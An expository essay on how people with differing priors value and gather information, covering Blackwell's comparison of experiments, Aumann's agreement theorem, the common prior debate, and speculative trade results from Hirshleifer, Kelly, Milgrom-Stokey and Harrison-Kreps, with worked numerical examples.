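# Why people with different priors gather information differently: disagreement, speculative trade and the value of information

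## Priors, experiments and what information is worth to one person

In economics and decision theory, the value of information is how much better a person expects to do if she learns something before making a decision than if she decides without it. This is why an oil firm pays for a test well and a hospital pays for a scan. The value depends on the stakes, the quality of the evidence and what the person already believes. Her beliefs matter because a result that could not change her decision has no value to her, however accurate it is.

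People who start from different beliefs value the same evidence differently. Two geologists with the same maps and training may still disagree about whether a field holds oil, and the one who is nearly certain will see less reason to pay for a survey. Most economic models exclude such cases by assuming that people who disagree must have seen different information. In a smaller literature dating from the 1970s, researchers drop that assumption and study whether people with different starting beliefs trade with each other, how much each will spend to find out who is right, which tests each would choose, and when they would rather wait for events to resolve the disagreement.

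### Bayes' rule and the worth of a test

Ann owns a field and must decide whether to drill for water. The field is in one of two *states*, state 1 if there is water under it and state 0 if there is none. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to each state before she sees the evidence, say 0.7 for state 1. Her *posterior* is the probability she gives afterwards. An *experiment* is any source of evidence, from a laboratory test to a newspaper column. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) follows the standard practice of describing an experiment by how probable each signal is in each state. These probabilities don't depend on anyone's prior, so Ann and her neighbour Bob, whose prior on water is 0.3, can agree on all of them and still expect different results.

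Suppose a survey gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever state holds. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) ÷ P(signal)

The last term is the overall probability of the signal, summed over the states. By Ann's prior, a "water" result has probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and it raises her probability of water to 0.56 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.90. A "dry" result lowers it to 0.14 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.37. Working in odds is often quicker. A "water" result is four times as likely if there is water as if there is none, so it multiplies anybody's odds of water by four. Ann's go from 7:3 to 28:3, and Bob's from 3:7 to 12:7.

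Ann's two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, average to 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 = 0.70, which is her prior. For every experiment and every prior, a person's expectation of her own posterior equals her prior. Probability theorists call this the *martingale property*. If Ann expected the survey to raise her confidence on balance, she would already have reason to be more confident. The property applies when Ann uses her own prior to predict her own belief, but it need not hold when she predicts Bob's.

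Now give her a payoff of 1 for matching the state, by drilling where there is water or leaving a dry field alone, and 0 otherwise. Without the survey she drills and expects 0.7. With it, she drills after "water" and leaves the field alone after "dry", and she expects to be right 80 per cent of the time. The survey is worth 0.1 to her. In general:

value of information = (expected payoff when she acts on the signal) − (expected payoff when she acts on the prior alone)

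Ann computes both terms using her own prior. To get the first, she finds the best action after each signal and the payoff she would then expect, and averages these payoffs, weighting each by the probability she gives the signal. For one person deciding alone, the value of information is never negative, since she can always ignore the signal.

Someone with a prior of 0.5 would get only 0.5 without the survey, so the same survey is worth 0.3 to him. It is worth nothing to someone with a prior of 0.9, because even a "dry" result would leave him at 0.69, still in favour of drilling. He can accept that the survey is accurate and expect it to shift his opinion, and still have no reason to pay for it.

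So far, people who were less certain have been willing to pay more for a test. The direction of a person's belief also matters, as two lopsided tests show. Test X is a narrow probe that strikes water half the time when there is water and never when there is none, so a strike proves state 1 but a miss doesn't settle the question. Test Y proves a dry field dry half the time and otherwise gives no result. Ann, who puts the probability of water at 0.7, has no use for X. A strike would confirm her plan to drill, and a miss would only lower her probability to 0.35 ÷ 0.65, about 0.54, so she would drill in either case. She thinks Y has a 15 per cent chance of saving her from a mistake, which makes it worth 0.15 to her. For Bob, X is worth 0.15 and Y is worth nothing.

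| Prior on state 1 | Payoff with no test | Value of the 0.8 survey | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Each of them, deciding alone, would pay for the test that could prove their own view wrong. The person at 0.9 would still pay a little for Y but nothing for the survey, because only proof could change that person's mind. If Ann and Bob had to share one test, they would disagree about which to buy, even though they agree about how both tests work.

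### Tests that everyone ranks alike

Ann and Bob would agree on how to rank some pairs of tests despite their different priors. Neither would choose a survey of accuracy 0.7 over one of accuracy 0.8 at the same price, because anyone with the better survey can reproduce the worse one and use it in the same way. They can roll a die for each result and reverse the result if the die lands on six, which lowers the accuracy to 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7. One experiment is *more informative* than another, in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, if adding noise that does not depend on the state can turn the first into the second. The second is then a *garbling* of the first.

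In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) used Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman's definition, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets a person achieve any pattern of expected losses across the states that the other allows. He proved that this is equivalent to requiring that, in every decision problem and for any weights on the states, the lowest expected loss is no higher with the more informative experiment than with the other. Any person's prior can supply those weights, so the order ranks two experiments exactly when people would agree on the ranking whatever their priors and whatever decision they face.

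He also proved that nobody does worse with an experiment than with a garbling of it. With two states the converse also holds, so if everybody would do at least as well with one experiment as with another, the second must be a garbling of the first. He left the converse open for more than two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments that have finitely many outcomes, and removes that restriction.

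When there are two states and each test has two results, Blackwell's comparison uses only the two posteriors that each test can produce from an even prior. One test is more informative than another exactly when its posteriors enclose the other's. The 0.8 survey gives 0.2 and 0.8, which enclose the weaker survey's 0.3 and 0.7. Test X gives 1/3 and 1, while Y gives 0 and 2/3. Neither pair encloses the other, so no ranking of X and Y can hold for everybody.

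Universal agreement does occur in practical problems. Blackwell's application concerns two traits whose frequencies in a population are known, say 10 per cent and 30 per cent. An investigator wants to learn whether the traits occur independently or overlap to some other specified extent, and can draw each subject from one of four groups, the people with or without each trait. Always drawing from the rarest group is more informative than any other plan, so investigators with any prior on the question would choose it. If that group is unavailable, universal agreement ends, because Blackwell's conditions do not rank drawing from people with the more common trait against drawing from people without it.

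Agreement is even harder with three or more states. Blackwell considered a test that comes out positive with probability 0 in the first state, 1/2 in the second and 1 in the third, which looks like a strong test. Among tests with two results, it is more informative only than those whose probability of a positive result in the second state is exactly the average of the probabilities in the other two, and an arbitrarily small change in the weaker test can undo the ranking. Pairs like X and Y are more typical than pairs like the two surveys.

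To establish that one experiment is more informative than another, Blackwell's proof needs to check only the decision problems with equal weights on the states, because scaling the losses in a state has the same effect as changing its weight. Ann, who favours water by 7 to 3 and has equal stakes in the two states, will therefore choose among tests just as someone would who thinks the states equally likely but has 7 to gain from being right about water and 3 from being right about a dry field. An onlooker who sees only her choice of test cannot tell whether she is optimistic about water or has more to gain from being right about it.

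### Two ways to disagree

Suppose Ann puts the chance of water at 0.8 and Bob puts it at 0.2. They may disagree because they have seen different evidence. Perhaps both began at 0.5, and each privately commissioned a survey with accuracy 0.8. Hers came back "water" and his came back "dry". Once they tell each other their numbers, each can work out what the other's survey found. The two results cancel, and both return to 0.5.

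Alternatively, neither has any private evidence, and 0.8 and 0.2 are their starting beliefs. Ann then learns nothing about the field from Bob's number. Both know that they disagree and that no hidden fact explains it, and neither sees this as a reason to change their belief. Economists call this *differing* or *heterogeneous priors*. The *common prior* assumption is that people with the same information would hold the same beliefs.

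Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem (1976) shows that if two people have a common prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) repeats the phrase that such people "cannot agree to disagree".

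The proof divides the possible states into cells, separately for Ann and for Bob. Each person knows which of their own cells contains the true state, but not where in the cell it lies. A fact is common knowledge when it holds throughout some set of states, M, that contains the true state and is both a union of Ann's cells and a union of Bob's. If it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for water is 0.8, then it is 0.8 in each of her cells inside M. The average over those cells, which is the prior probability of water given M, is therefore also 0.8. By the same reasoning, Bob's posterior equals his prior probability of water given M. If Ann and Bob share a prior, these probabilities are the same, so their posteriors are equal. If their priors differ, their posteriors can differ even when both posteriors are common knowledge.

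### Whether rational people must share a prior

The assumption that rational people share a prior might look like a technical convenience, but the theorem makes it important. If the assumption is right, open disagreement always means that somebody has reasoned badly or has not listened. But if rational people can have different priors, disagreement may be an ordinary fact about people that a theory of evidence has to accommodate.

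John Harsanyi, who worked out the theory of games with incomplete information in the late 1960s, held that rational people share a common prior. Hédoin separates this position into a practical point and a claim about reason. The practical point is that a common prior is convenient, because it turns a game in which players are unsure about each other into one in which chance moves first and the players see different parts of the result. The claim about reason is that when all information is public, people have nothing left to disagree about, and principles such as simplicity can determine the prior a rational person should hold.

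Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gave the fullest defence of the common prior assumption. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, a person's choices reveal both her utilities, meaning how much she wants each outcome, and her probabilities. Yet economists let utilities vary freely from person to person while insisting on common probabilities. Aumann thought they had good reason to treat the two differently. Tastes are personal, and nobody can sensibly ask an expert what his own tastes should be, but people do ask experts for probabilities and criticise each other for wishful thinking. He argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

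Aumann also argued that common priors are useful, because without them game theory loses much of its power to predict. He constructed a game in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Ordinary analysis gives a single solution, in which one player wins 1 from the other. If priors may differ, there is also a consistent outcome in which both players expect to win 3, because each believes he is twice as likely to win 9 as to lose 9. Almost anything becomes possible, and the analysis no longer reflects the players' conflict of interest. This gives theorists a reason to prefer common priors, but it isn't evidence that people have them.

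The strength of the common prior assumption depends on how broadly "information" is defined. Aumann allowed the word to cover experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. If the definition is that broad, almost any difference of opinion counts as a difference in information, and it is hard to see what could refute the assumption.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, considered Aumann's puzzle about utilities and probabilities and reached the opposite conclusion. The argument he found most compelling is that, by the agreement theorem, common priors would make open disagreement impossible, yet apparently rational people openly disagree all the time, so the assumption is false. A similar argument applies to markets, because under the no-trade theorems people with a common prior should not trade on their opinions alone. Some object that differing priors can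 explain anything. Morris replied, in Hédoin's summary, that differing tastes can explain anything too, and economists readily allow those. The reply seems fair to me, but it addresses only the argument that the common prior assumption is useful. Harsanyi and Aumann can still answer that people who openly disagree are less rational than they appear.

A milder defence of the assumption is that enough shared observation will gradually remove disagreement. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, identify this as the defence economists use most often. Suppose Ann starts at 0.8 and Bob at 0.2, and they watch a run of surveys in which "water" results outnumber "dry" ones by three. She moves to 0.996 and he moves to 0.94, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.6 to less than 0.06. But her odds are still sixteen times his, as they were at the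 start, and the convergence depends on both of them knowing how accurate the surveys are. The defence also doesn't cover decisions that people must make before the evidence is in.

Faruk Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, raised a more basic problem about what a prior is. On one reading, people actually held their priors at an earlier time, before they received private information. A common prior then has a clear meaning, but people need not have held the same beliefs at that time. On the other reading, there was no such time, and the theorist uses the prior as notation for what each person believes now, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. Nobody ever held this prior, and it is unclear what we are assuming when we say that it is common.

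Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. If people with the same information always assign the same probabilities, and if they update by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. Hédoin objects that the first condition just restates the common prior assumption, and this objection looks right.

Bonanno and Nehring (1998), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, used one of Gul's own examples to give him a better answer. One person knows whether it is raining. A second person does not, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. The first person cannot tell which, and thinks the two equally likely whether or not it is raining. These beliefs cannot come from a common prior. The first person believes the second person's probability is unrelated to the weather, so anyone who shared that prior would give rain the same probability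 in both cases. Yet the two do not openly disagree about any event, so Aumann's theorem does not show that they lack a common prior.

A suitable bet can produce an open disagreement. Suppose a ticket's payoff depends on the weather and on the second person's probability of rain. If that probability is 0.4, the ticket pays nothing if it rains and 0.20 if it is dry. If the probability is 0.5, the ticket pays 0.22 if it rains and 0.02 if it is dry. In every case the first person values the ticket at 0.11 and the second values it at 0.12, and both know this. Bonanno and Nehring proved that, for two people, a weak form of the common prior assumption is equivalent to the absence of all open disagreements of this general kind. The assumption can therefore be understood without imagining a past in which people shared a prior, as a strong claim about what they believe now.

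Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turned to where priors come from. He imagined each person at a still earlier point, unsure which prior she will end up with. Her beliefs at that point, her *pre-prior*, cover both the state of the world and the priors that people will receive. Hanson's one condition was that her actual prior must be what she would get by updating her pre-prior on who received which prior.

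Ann's prior probability of water is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.3. Suppose Ann thinks that a shuffle of genes, unconnected to groundwater, gave them those priors and could as easily have given them the reverse. Learning who received which prior then gives her no information about water, so her updated probability must be the same in both cases. Hanson's condition requires it to be 0.7 in one case and 0.3 in the other, so she cannot meet the condition while holding this view of where the priors came from. To keep her 0.7, she must believe that she would have received so high a prior only in situations where water was more likely, and that Bob's prior is linked to the truth only through hers. Bob must likewise believe that he would have received so low a prior only in situations where water was less likely, and that Ann's prior is linked to the truth only through his.

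Two people with different priors can therefore meet the condition only if they also disagree about how those priors arose. Hanson doubted that many real disagreements qualify. His example is two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can attribute the disagreement to inherited temperament, because the rules of inheritance are the same for everyone and have nothing to do with the size of the universe.

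The argument makes it harder to dismiss a disagreement as a matter of temperament. Its weak point is that it depends on a stage whose beliefs Hanson himself calls counterfactual. A reader who shares Gul's doubt that an earlier prior has any meaning could doubt an even earlier one for the same reason.

Economists who build models with differing priors usually don't say whose prior is right. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz models two bargainers who each expect to have the upper hand, and he defines no "true" probability. Following Savage, he treats each bargainer's beliefs as part of that person's preferences. A bargainer takes the other side's beliefs into account only because they affect what the other side will do.

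## Speculative trade and the value of news, 1956 to 1996

A person deciding alone can always ignore information, but a trader in a market is affected by what other people learn, because prices move when they learn it. News can therefore be worth a lot to one trader and nothing to traders as a group, and traders will sometimes pay to delay it.

### News that only moves wealth around

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a market in which everyone has the same beliefs, tastes and supply of corn. Each person has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good or 80 if it is bad. Everyone puts the chance of a good harvest at 0.6. A claim to one unit of corn after a good harvest trades for 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit after a bad harvest trades for 0.5. Utility is logarithmic, so doubling a person's consumption adds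 the same amount of utility whether he starts rich or poor.

Suppose one person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. He sells his 80 units of bad-harvest corn, which he knows will never exist, for 40 units of present corn, and uses those to buy 133 more units of good-harvest corn. If he learns that the harvest will be bad, he makes the opposite trade and ends up with 200 units instead of 80. Before he hears the news, access to it is worth about as much to him as doubling next year's corn.

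If everybody gets the same news, nobody gains, because there is no more corn than before and no one will take the losing side of the trade. Prices adjust until people are content to keep what they have, and they consume what they would have consumed without the news. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for the news. The secret trader's profit comes entirely from the people he trades with.

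That trader can do better by speculating. He puts all his wealth into good-harvest claims at 0.3, announces what he knows, and sells some of the claims once the price has risen to 0.5. This doubles his gain in expected utility and gives him a reason to publish the news as soon as he has bought the claims.

News can add to total wealth when people use it to decide what to produce. Hirshleifer supposed that each person could also invest one unit of present corn to get either 25 extra units only if the harvest is good or 24 only if it is bad. At the original prices these are worth 7.5 and 12, so everybody prepares for a bad harvest. Public news of a good harvest makes them all switch, and they end up with more corn. A person who learns the news secretly keeps preparing for a bad harvest, even though he knows the harvest will be good, because other people will still pay him 12 for claims to that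 corn.

Public news can also do harm if it arrives too early. Suppose Ann's field yields 1.6 in a wet year and 0.4 in a dry one, Bob's field does the reverse, and both think the two kinds of year equally likely. If they agree to pool their harvests, each is sure of 1. Each person's expected log harvest is (ln 1.6 + ln 0.4) ÷ 2 = −0.223 without the agreement and ln 1 = 0 with it. A reliable forecast published before they sign would prevent the deal, because the person it favoured would no longer want to share. Each would give up as much as 20 per cent of an insured harvest to delay the forecast until they had signed. Hirshleifer showed that risk-averse people who only exchange goods would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. After trading, they have no reason to pay the outsider to reveal the news or withhold it.

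John Marshall made this last point precise in 1974. As Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, restate it, if people have identical priors and can trade both before and after a public announcement, the announcement has no value to anyone and leads to no further trade. Hakansson, Kunkel and Ohlson (1982), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for Information to have Social Value*, studied when public information can make people better off even though they only exchange goods. They found that this depends closely on how efficiently the market already allocates goods and risks, how similar people's priors are, and how similar their *information structures* are, meaning the probabilities they attach to each signal in each state. Priors and information structures are both beliefs, so disagreement about either can give value to an announcement that would have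 none under Marshall's assumptions.

Jerry Green studied markets with a limited set of futures contracts and found that a more informative experiment, in Blackwell's sense, is not generally better for the economy.

### A bet and the test that settles it

When people's beliefs differ, each thinks he has superior information. Hirshleifer noticed that each therefore sees a public test as a way to publicise what he already knows, and expects to profit from it as the secret trader does. His example is a horse race that costs $100 to stage and yields $5 of useful knowledge about breeding. An owner convinced that his horse is the fastest might expect to win $90 in bets, which is too little to pay for the race, but several such owners can share the cost and will stage it. In *Speculation and Equilibrium* (1975), Hirshleifer identified differences in belief as the source of speculation. People who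 differ only in their willingness to bear risk can take suitable positions before the news arrives, and do not need to bet on what it will be.

The size of the expected gain is easy to work out for a simple bet. Suppose again that Ann and Bob have priors of 0.8 and 0.2 on water and no private evidence. Neither owns the field, and each has wealth of 1 and logarithmic utility. They can trade a claim that pays 1 if there is water and another that pays 1 if there is none. A person with logarithmic utility divides her spending between the two claims in proportion to her probabilities. The claims therefore trade at 0.5 each, halfway between the two priors. Ann spends 0.8 on water claims and 0.2 on dry claims, which gives her 1.6 if there is water and 0.4 if there is not. Bob ends up with 0.4 and 1.6. Their total wealth is 2 in both cases, just as it was before. But Ann's expected log wealth has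 risen from 0 to

0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.193

and Bob's has risen by the same amount according to his own prior. The gain increases quickly with the distance between them. With priors of 0.6 and 0.4 it would be only 0.020.

Suppose a perfect test for water is available. If somebody publishes the result before Ann and Bob trade, they agree about the field and have nothing to bet on, so each loses the expected gain of 0.193. If nobody ever finds out whether there is water, they cannot bet either, because they could never decide who had won. A test whose result arrives after they have traded makes the bet possible, and each would pay up to 17.5 per cent of their wealth for it. Together they would spend up to 0.35 on a test that helps nobody decide where to drill and creates no wealth. Whether an outsider should count their expected gains as real is a separate question, since only one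 of them can be right.

Publishing the result of an imperfect test before trading reduces the gain each trader expects but doesn't eliminate it. If the survey has accuracy 0.8 and everyone will eventually learn the truth, a "water" result moves Ann to 0.94 and Bob to 0.5, so they still disagree and still bet. Averaged over the two possible results, each expects a gain of 0.143, compared with 0.193 without the survey. In a setting like this, people who disagree would rather bet before investigating.

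### What a private signal is worth to a bettor

Ann might prefer to see the test result privately and bet on it. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found the value of such a signal while looking for a way to measure how useful a noisy communication line is. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still taking bets at the old odds. The teams are evenly matched, so every bet pays even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler bets everything on each game and doubles his money every time.

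If the wire is wrong 20 per cent of the time, betting everything still gives the highest average wealth, but over a long series of games the gambler is certain to go broke. Kelly instead had him maximise the long-run growth rate of his wealth, which means maximising the expected logarithm of his wealth at each bet. The best stake is then 60 per cent of his wealth, and the natural logarithm of his wealth grows by an average of 0.193 per game. This equals Ann's expected gain, because a gambler who starts at 0.5 and gets a signal with accuracy 0.8 bets with the same belief as Ann and at the same price.

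Ann, however, has that belief without any signal. To find what a signal would add for her, we can follow Kelly's general argument. A bettor who maximises expected log wealth spends a share of it on each outcome equal to the probability he gives that outcome. If an outcome has price *q* and he gave it probability *p*, its occurrence multiplies his wealth by *p* ÷ *q*, so his log wealth changes by ln *p* − ln *q*. A private signal replaces his prior with his posterior in the first term and leaves the second term alone. The price therefore cancels when we compare betting with and without the signal:

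value of a private signal = expected value of (ln posterior − ln prior), both taken at the true state

This quantity is the *mutual information* between the signal and the state. It depends on the signal's accuracy and the bettor's prior, but not on the odds. A perfect signal produces a posterior of 1 on the truth, so it is worth 0.8 × ln(1 ÷ 0.8) + 0.2 × ln(1 ÷ 0.2) = 0.500 to someone with a prior of 0.8, and ln 2 = 0.693 to someone with a prior of 0.5.

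| Prior on water | Price of a water claim | Expected gain with no signal | Expected gain with a perfect signal | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.693 |

The bet is worth 0.193 to Ann when she disagrees with the market and nothing when she agrees. The private signal is worth 0.500 to her in both cases, so disagreement gives her a reason to bet but no reason to pay more for the signal. A person who is less sure than Ann will pay more for the signal whatever the odds are.

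Kelly's result requires that the track take no cut, that the odds stay fixed when the informed gambler bets, and that he can place a separate bet on every outcome, as in a horse race. In a general market, he can only buy shares whose returns depend on the state in some complicated way. Erkip and Cover (1998) note in *The Efficiency of Investment Information* that mutual information is then only an upper limit on what the signal can add.

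### Why private news need not lead to trade

The fixed odds are the least realistic of these conditions. If Bob knows that Ann has seen the result of a perfect test, he should wonder why she wants to bet. Milgrom and Stokey generalized this idea in the *no-trade theorem*. The theorem concerns traders who receive private signals after they have already traded as much as they want based on their priors. Under certain conditions, the signals cannot give them a reason to trade again, even though their posteriors now differ.

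One condition is that the traders hold *concordant* beliefs, meaning that they agree on the probability of every signal in every state. Ann and Bob hold concordant beliefs about the survey if both think it is right 80 per cent of the time, even though their priors on water are 0.8 and 0.2. Milgrom and Stokey also assumed that the traders are risk-averse or risk-neutral, and that they have traded claims on the state until no further trade in such claims could benefit them all. Finally, it must be common knowledge that everyone involved in a new trade finds it acceptable.

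The proof assumes that such a trade exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Take the set M from the proof of Aumann's theorem, which consists of whole cells for both Ann and Bob. In each of her cells inside M, Ann expects the trade to leave her at least as well off, and so does Bob in each of his.
2. Averaging over her cells, Ann expects the trade to be acceptable given M alone, before she sees any signal. Bob does too. If either of them strictly expects to gain, they could therefore have signed a contract before the signals arrived, to make the trade if M occurred and do nothing otherwise.
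3. The payments in that contract may depend on the signals as well as on the water. Replace them with their average over the signals, separately for each state. Ann and Bob calculate the same averages because they agree on how likely each signal is in each state, so whatever one pays, the other still receives.
4. Averaging takes out a side bet on the signals, and risk-averse people are no worse off without it. What remains is a contract on water alone that benefits one of them and harms neither.
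5. But they had already traded claims on water until no such contract was available.

So nobody can strictly gain from the new trade, and if everyone is strictly risk-averse, no trade takes place. Each person computes expected gains using their own prior, and these priors can differ. The proof does require Ann and Bob to agree about signals, because they must arrive at the same averages in the third step.

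The earlier bet illustrates the theorem. Ann and Bob have traded at 0.5, so she holds 1.6 if there is water and 0.4 if there is not, and he holds the reverse. The survey then reports "water", which raises Ann's probability to 0.94 and Bob's to 0.5. They still disagree, but they have no reason to bet again. Ann is four times as rich if there is water, so an extra unit of wealth is worth a quarter as much to her if there is water as if there is not. Her odds on water are 16 to 1, so she will exchange claims at 4 to 1. Bob's odds are even, but an extra unit is worth four times as much to him if there is water, so he will also exchange at 4 to 1. The price of a water claim therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.8 without any trade.

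An onlooker can also learn what the survey found from the movement in the price. The market odds have gone from 1:1 to 4:1, which is exactly the change that a "water" result from a survey with accuracy 0.8 should produce. Milgrom and Stokey proved that whenever prices reveal everything the traders know, the change in relative prices reflects the content of the news and does not depend on the traders' wealth, tastes or priors. In that case, a trader who has seen how prices moved no longer needs her own private signal.

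Suppose Bob thinks the survey is no better than tossing a coin. After a "water" result his probability stays at 0.2, and he will exchange claims at even odds, while Ann will exchange at 4 to 1. They trade again, and Ann buys more water claims. Milgrom and Stokey found that when everybody sees the news, the exact condition for no further trade is slightly weaker than concordance. People must agree on how strongly each result favours one state over another, but they can disagree about how often the result occurs. Disagreement about the field therefore produces one round of trade, while disagreement about how to read the news can produce a new round with every announcement.

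Milgrom and Stokey used a bet to show how important the common knowledge condition is. Ann wins a dollar from Bob in state 1 and pays him a dollar in state 0. A number from 1 to 5 is related to the state, and Ann and Bob share the following prior.

| Number | State 1 | State 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann learns only whether the number is in {1, 2}, in {3, 4} or equal to 5. Bob learns only whether it is 1, in {2, 3} or in {4, 5}. Suppose it is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4 and gives state 1 a probability of 2/3. Bob knows that it is 2 or 3 and gives state 0 a probability of 2/3, so both want to bet. Ann can work out that Bob would accept if the number were 3 or if it were 4, so she seems to learn nothing from his acceptance.

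The bet becomes less attractive to Ann if she reasons further. Bob would refuse if the number were 1, so if Ann had seen {1, 2} and Bob accepted, the number would have to be 2. That is bad for her, so she should refuse whenever she sees {1, 2}. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse whenever he sees {4, 5}. Bob would then accept only when he sees {2, 3}, so Ann, who has seen {3, 4}, can infer from his acceptance that the number is 3. At 3 the chances are even, so she refuses if she dislikes risk at all.

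Real traders may not reason this far, or may doubt that others do. The theorem is fragile because even small doubts about other people's rationality can allow large amounts of trade.

### Who would pay for private information

Hirshleifer and Marshall thought that private information was valuable because its owner, being small compared with the market, could trade on it at nearly unchanged prices. Milgrom and Stokey replied that, however small the trader, any attempt to profit from the information makes the price reflect it if other traders draw the right conclusions from his offers. In their model, private information therefore has no value to its owner, and they ended by asking why anyone would gather it.

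In 1980, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a paradox. If prices reflected everything that informed traders knew, nobody would pay for information, because anyone could infer it from prices for free. But if nobody paid for information, prices would not reflect any, and it would become profitable to buy some. So when information is costly, prices cannot be perfectly informative. Grossman and Stiglitz resolved the paradox with a model in which prices also move for other reasons, such as random changes in supply, so an uninformed trader cannot tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage. Some traders then buy information, and their number adjusts until the extra trading profits just cover the cost.

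Economists still disagree about how governments should respond to this spending. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) describe proposals ranging from subsidies for acquiring information to taxes on transactions, and consider the welfare effects of such policies largely unexplored.

Differing priors make some trade possible again, but they do not restore the value of secret evidence. Before Ann and Bob have traded, each can expect to gain 0.193 from trading. If Bob learns that Ann has secretly run a perfect test, he will refuse to bet, since she would offer only bets she was sure to win. Ann then loses the gain that their disagreement offered her. Weaker private evidence on both sides discourages betting without ruling it out. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, showed that each person will then bet on or against an event if the odds are good enough, but will refuse both bets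 at the odds in between.

In *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, Gagnon-Bartsch found that priors and evidence play similarly separate roles in contracts where one side's gain is the other's loss. The direction of trade follows the disagreement in priors. If a trade in one direction can benefit both sides, some trade in that direction still can after they swap their private information. An observer who sees Ann buying water claims from Bob therefore learns who was more optimistic to begin with, but may learn little about who has the better evidence.

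Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, asked how far beliefs can differ before people trade on new information. Zhang (2011), in lecture slides on the paper, explains that the answer depends on when people can trade. If they can sign contracts before any signals arrive, only concordant beliefs rule out trade. If they can trade only after each has seen a private signal, beliefs can differ somewhat more without leading to trade.

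For example, suppose Ann has a probe that correctly shows whether there is water under the field when it works, and gives no result when it fails. She thinks it works 90 per cent of the time and Bob thinks it works half the time, whether or not there is water. Before she uses it, they could bet on whether it will work. Once she has used it in private, she knows whether it worked, so he will not bet with her. They agree on what each result would imply about the water, so they have no reason to bet on that either. Morris also considered contracts that must give people a reason to report their signals honestly. This rules out some trades, so beliefs can differ more widely before any trade takes place.

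### Paying for the right to resell

In the no-trade theorem, people can trade claims on every state at the outset, so they can trade on all their disagreements at once. Real investors can usually trade only a few shares and bonds. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, studied a single share that investors can buy but cannot sell short (borrow and sell in the hope of buying it back at a lower price). They defined speculative behaviour as being willing to pay more for a share that can be resold than for the same share if it had to be kept for ever.

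In their example, the share pays a dividend of 1 or 0 each period. Two groups of investors both think that the next dividend depends only on the last one. After a dividend of 0, the first group thinks the next dividend will be 1 with probability 1/2, while the second group puts the probability at 1/3. After a dividend of 1, their probabilities are 1/3 and 3/4 respectively. Everyone values a payment one period away at 75 per cent of an immediate one, and each group has enough money to buy all the shares.

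| Last dividend | Worth to first group if kept for ever | Worth to second group if kept for ever | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.91 | 2.08 |

The second group values the share more highly in both cases. If it always held the share, the price would be 1.45 after a dividend of 0 and 1.91 after a dividend of 1. But then someone in the first group could buy after a dividend of 0, wait for a dividend of 1, collect it and sell to the second group for 1.91. By the first group's beliefs this plan is worth 1.75, which is more than the share costs, so the first group bids up the price. The second group can now buy after a dividend of 1 and plan to sell to the first group after a dividend of 0, so it bids up the price too. The process ends at prices of 1.85 and 2.08. At these prices the share changes hands whenever the dividend changes, and it always costs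 more than anyone thinks its dividends are worth.

This example depends heavily on the ban on short sales, because without it investors who thought the share too expensive would sell it short and push the price back down. Harrison and Kreps expected that speculation would survive in some form if short sales were possible, though it would be harder to see. Speculation disappears if investors can trade a full set of claims at the start, because they then do not need to wait for news and trade again.

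The two groups never learn, because each is certain of its own probabilities whatever dividends it sees. *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning* (Morris 1995, a working paper published in 1996) drops this assumption. In its model, a share pays a dividend with the same unknown probability in every period, and investors learn about that probability from past dividends. One investor starts by treating all values of the probability as equally likely. After *s* dividends in *t* periods, she puts the chance of a dividend in the next period at (*s* + 1) ÷ (*t* + 2). A second investor, who represents ignorance in another standard way, puts it at (*s* + ½) ÷ (*t* + 1).

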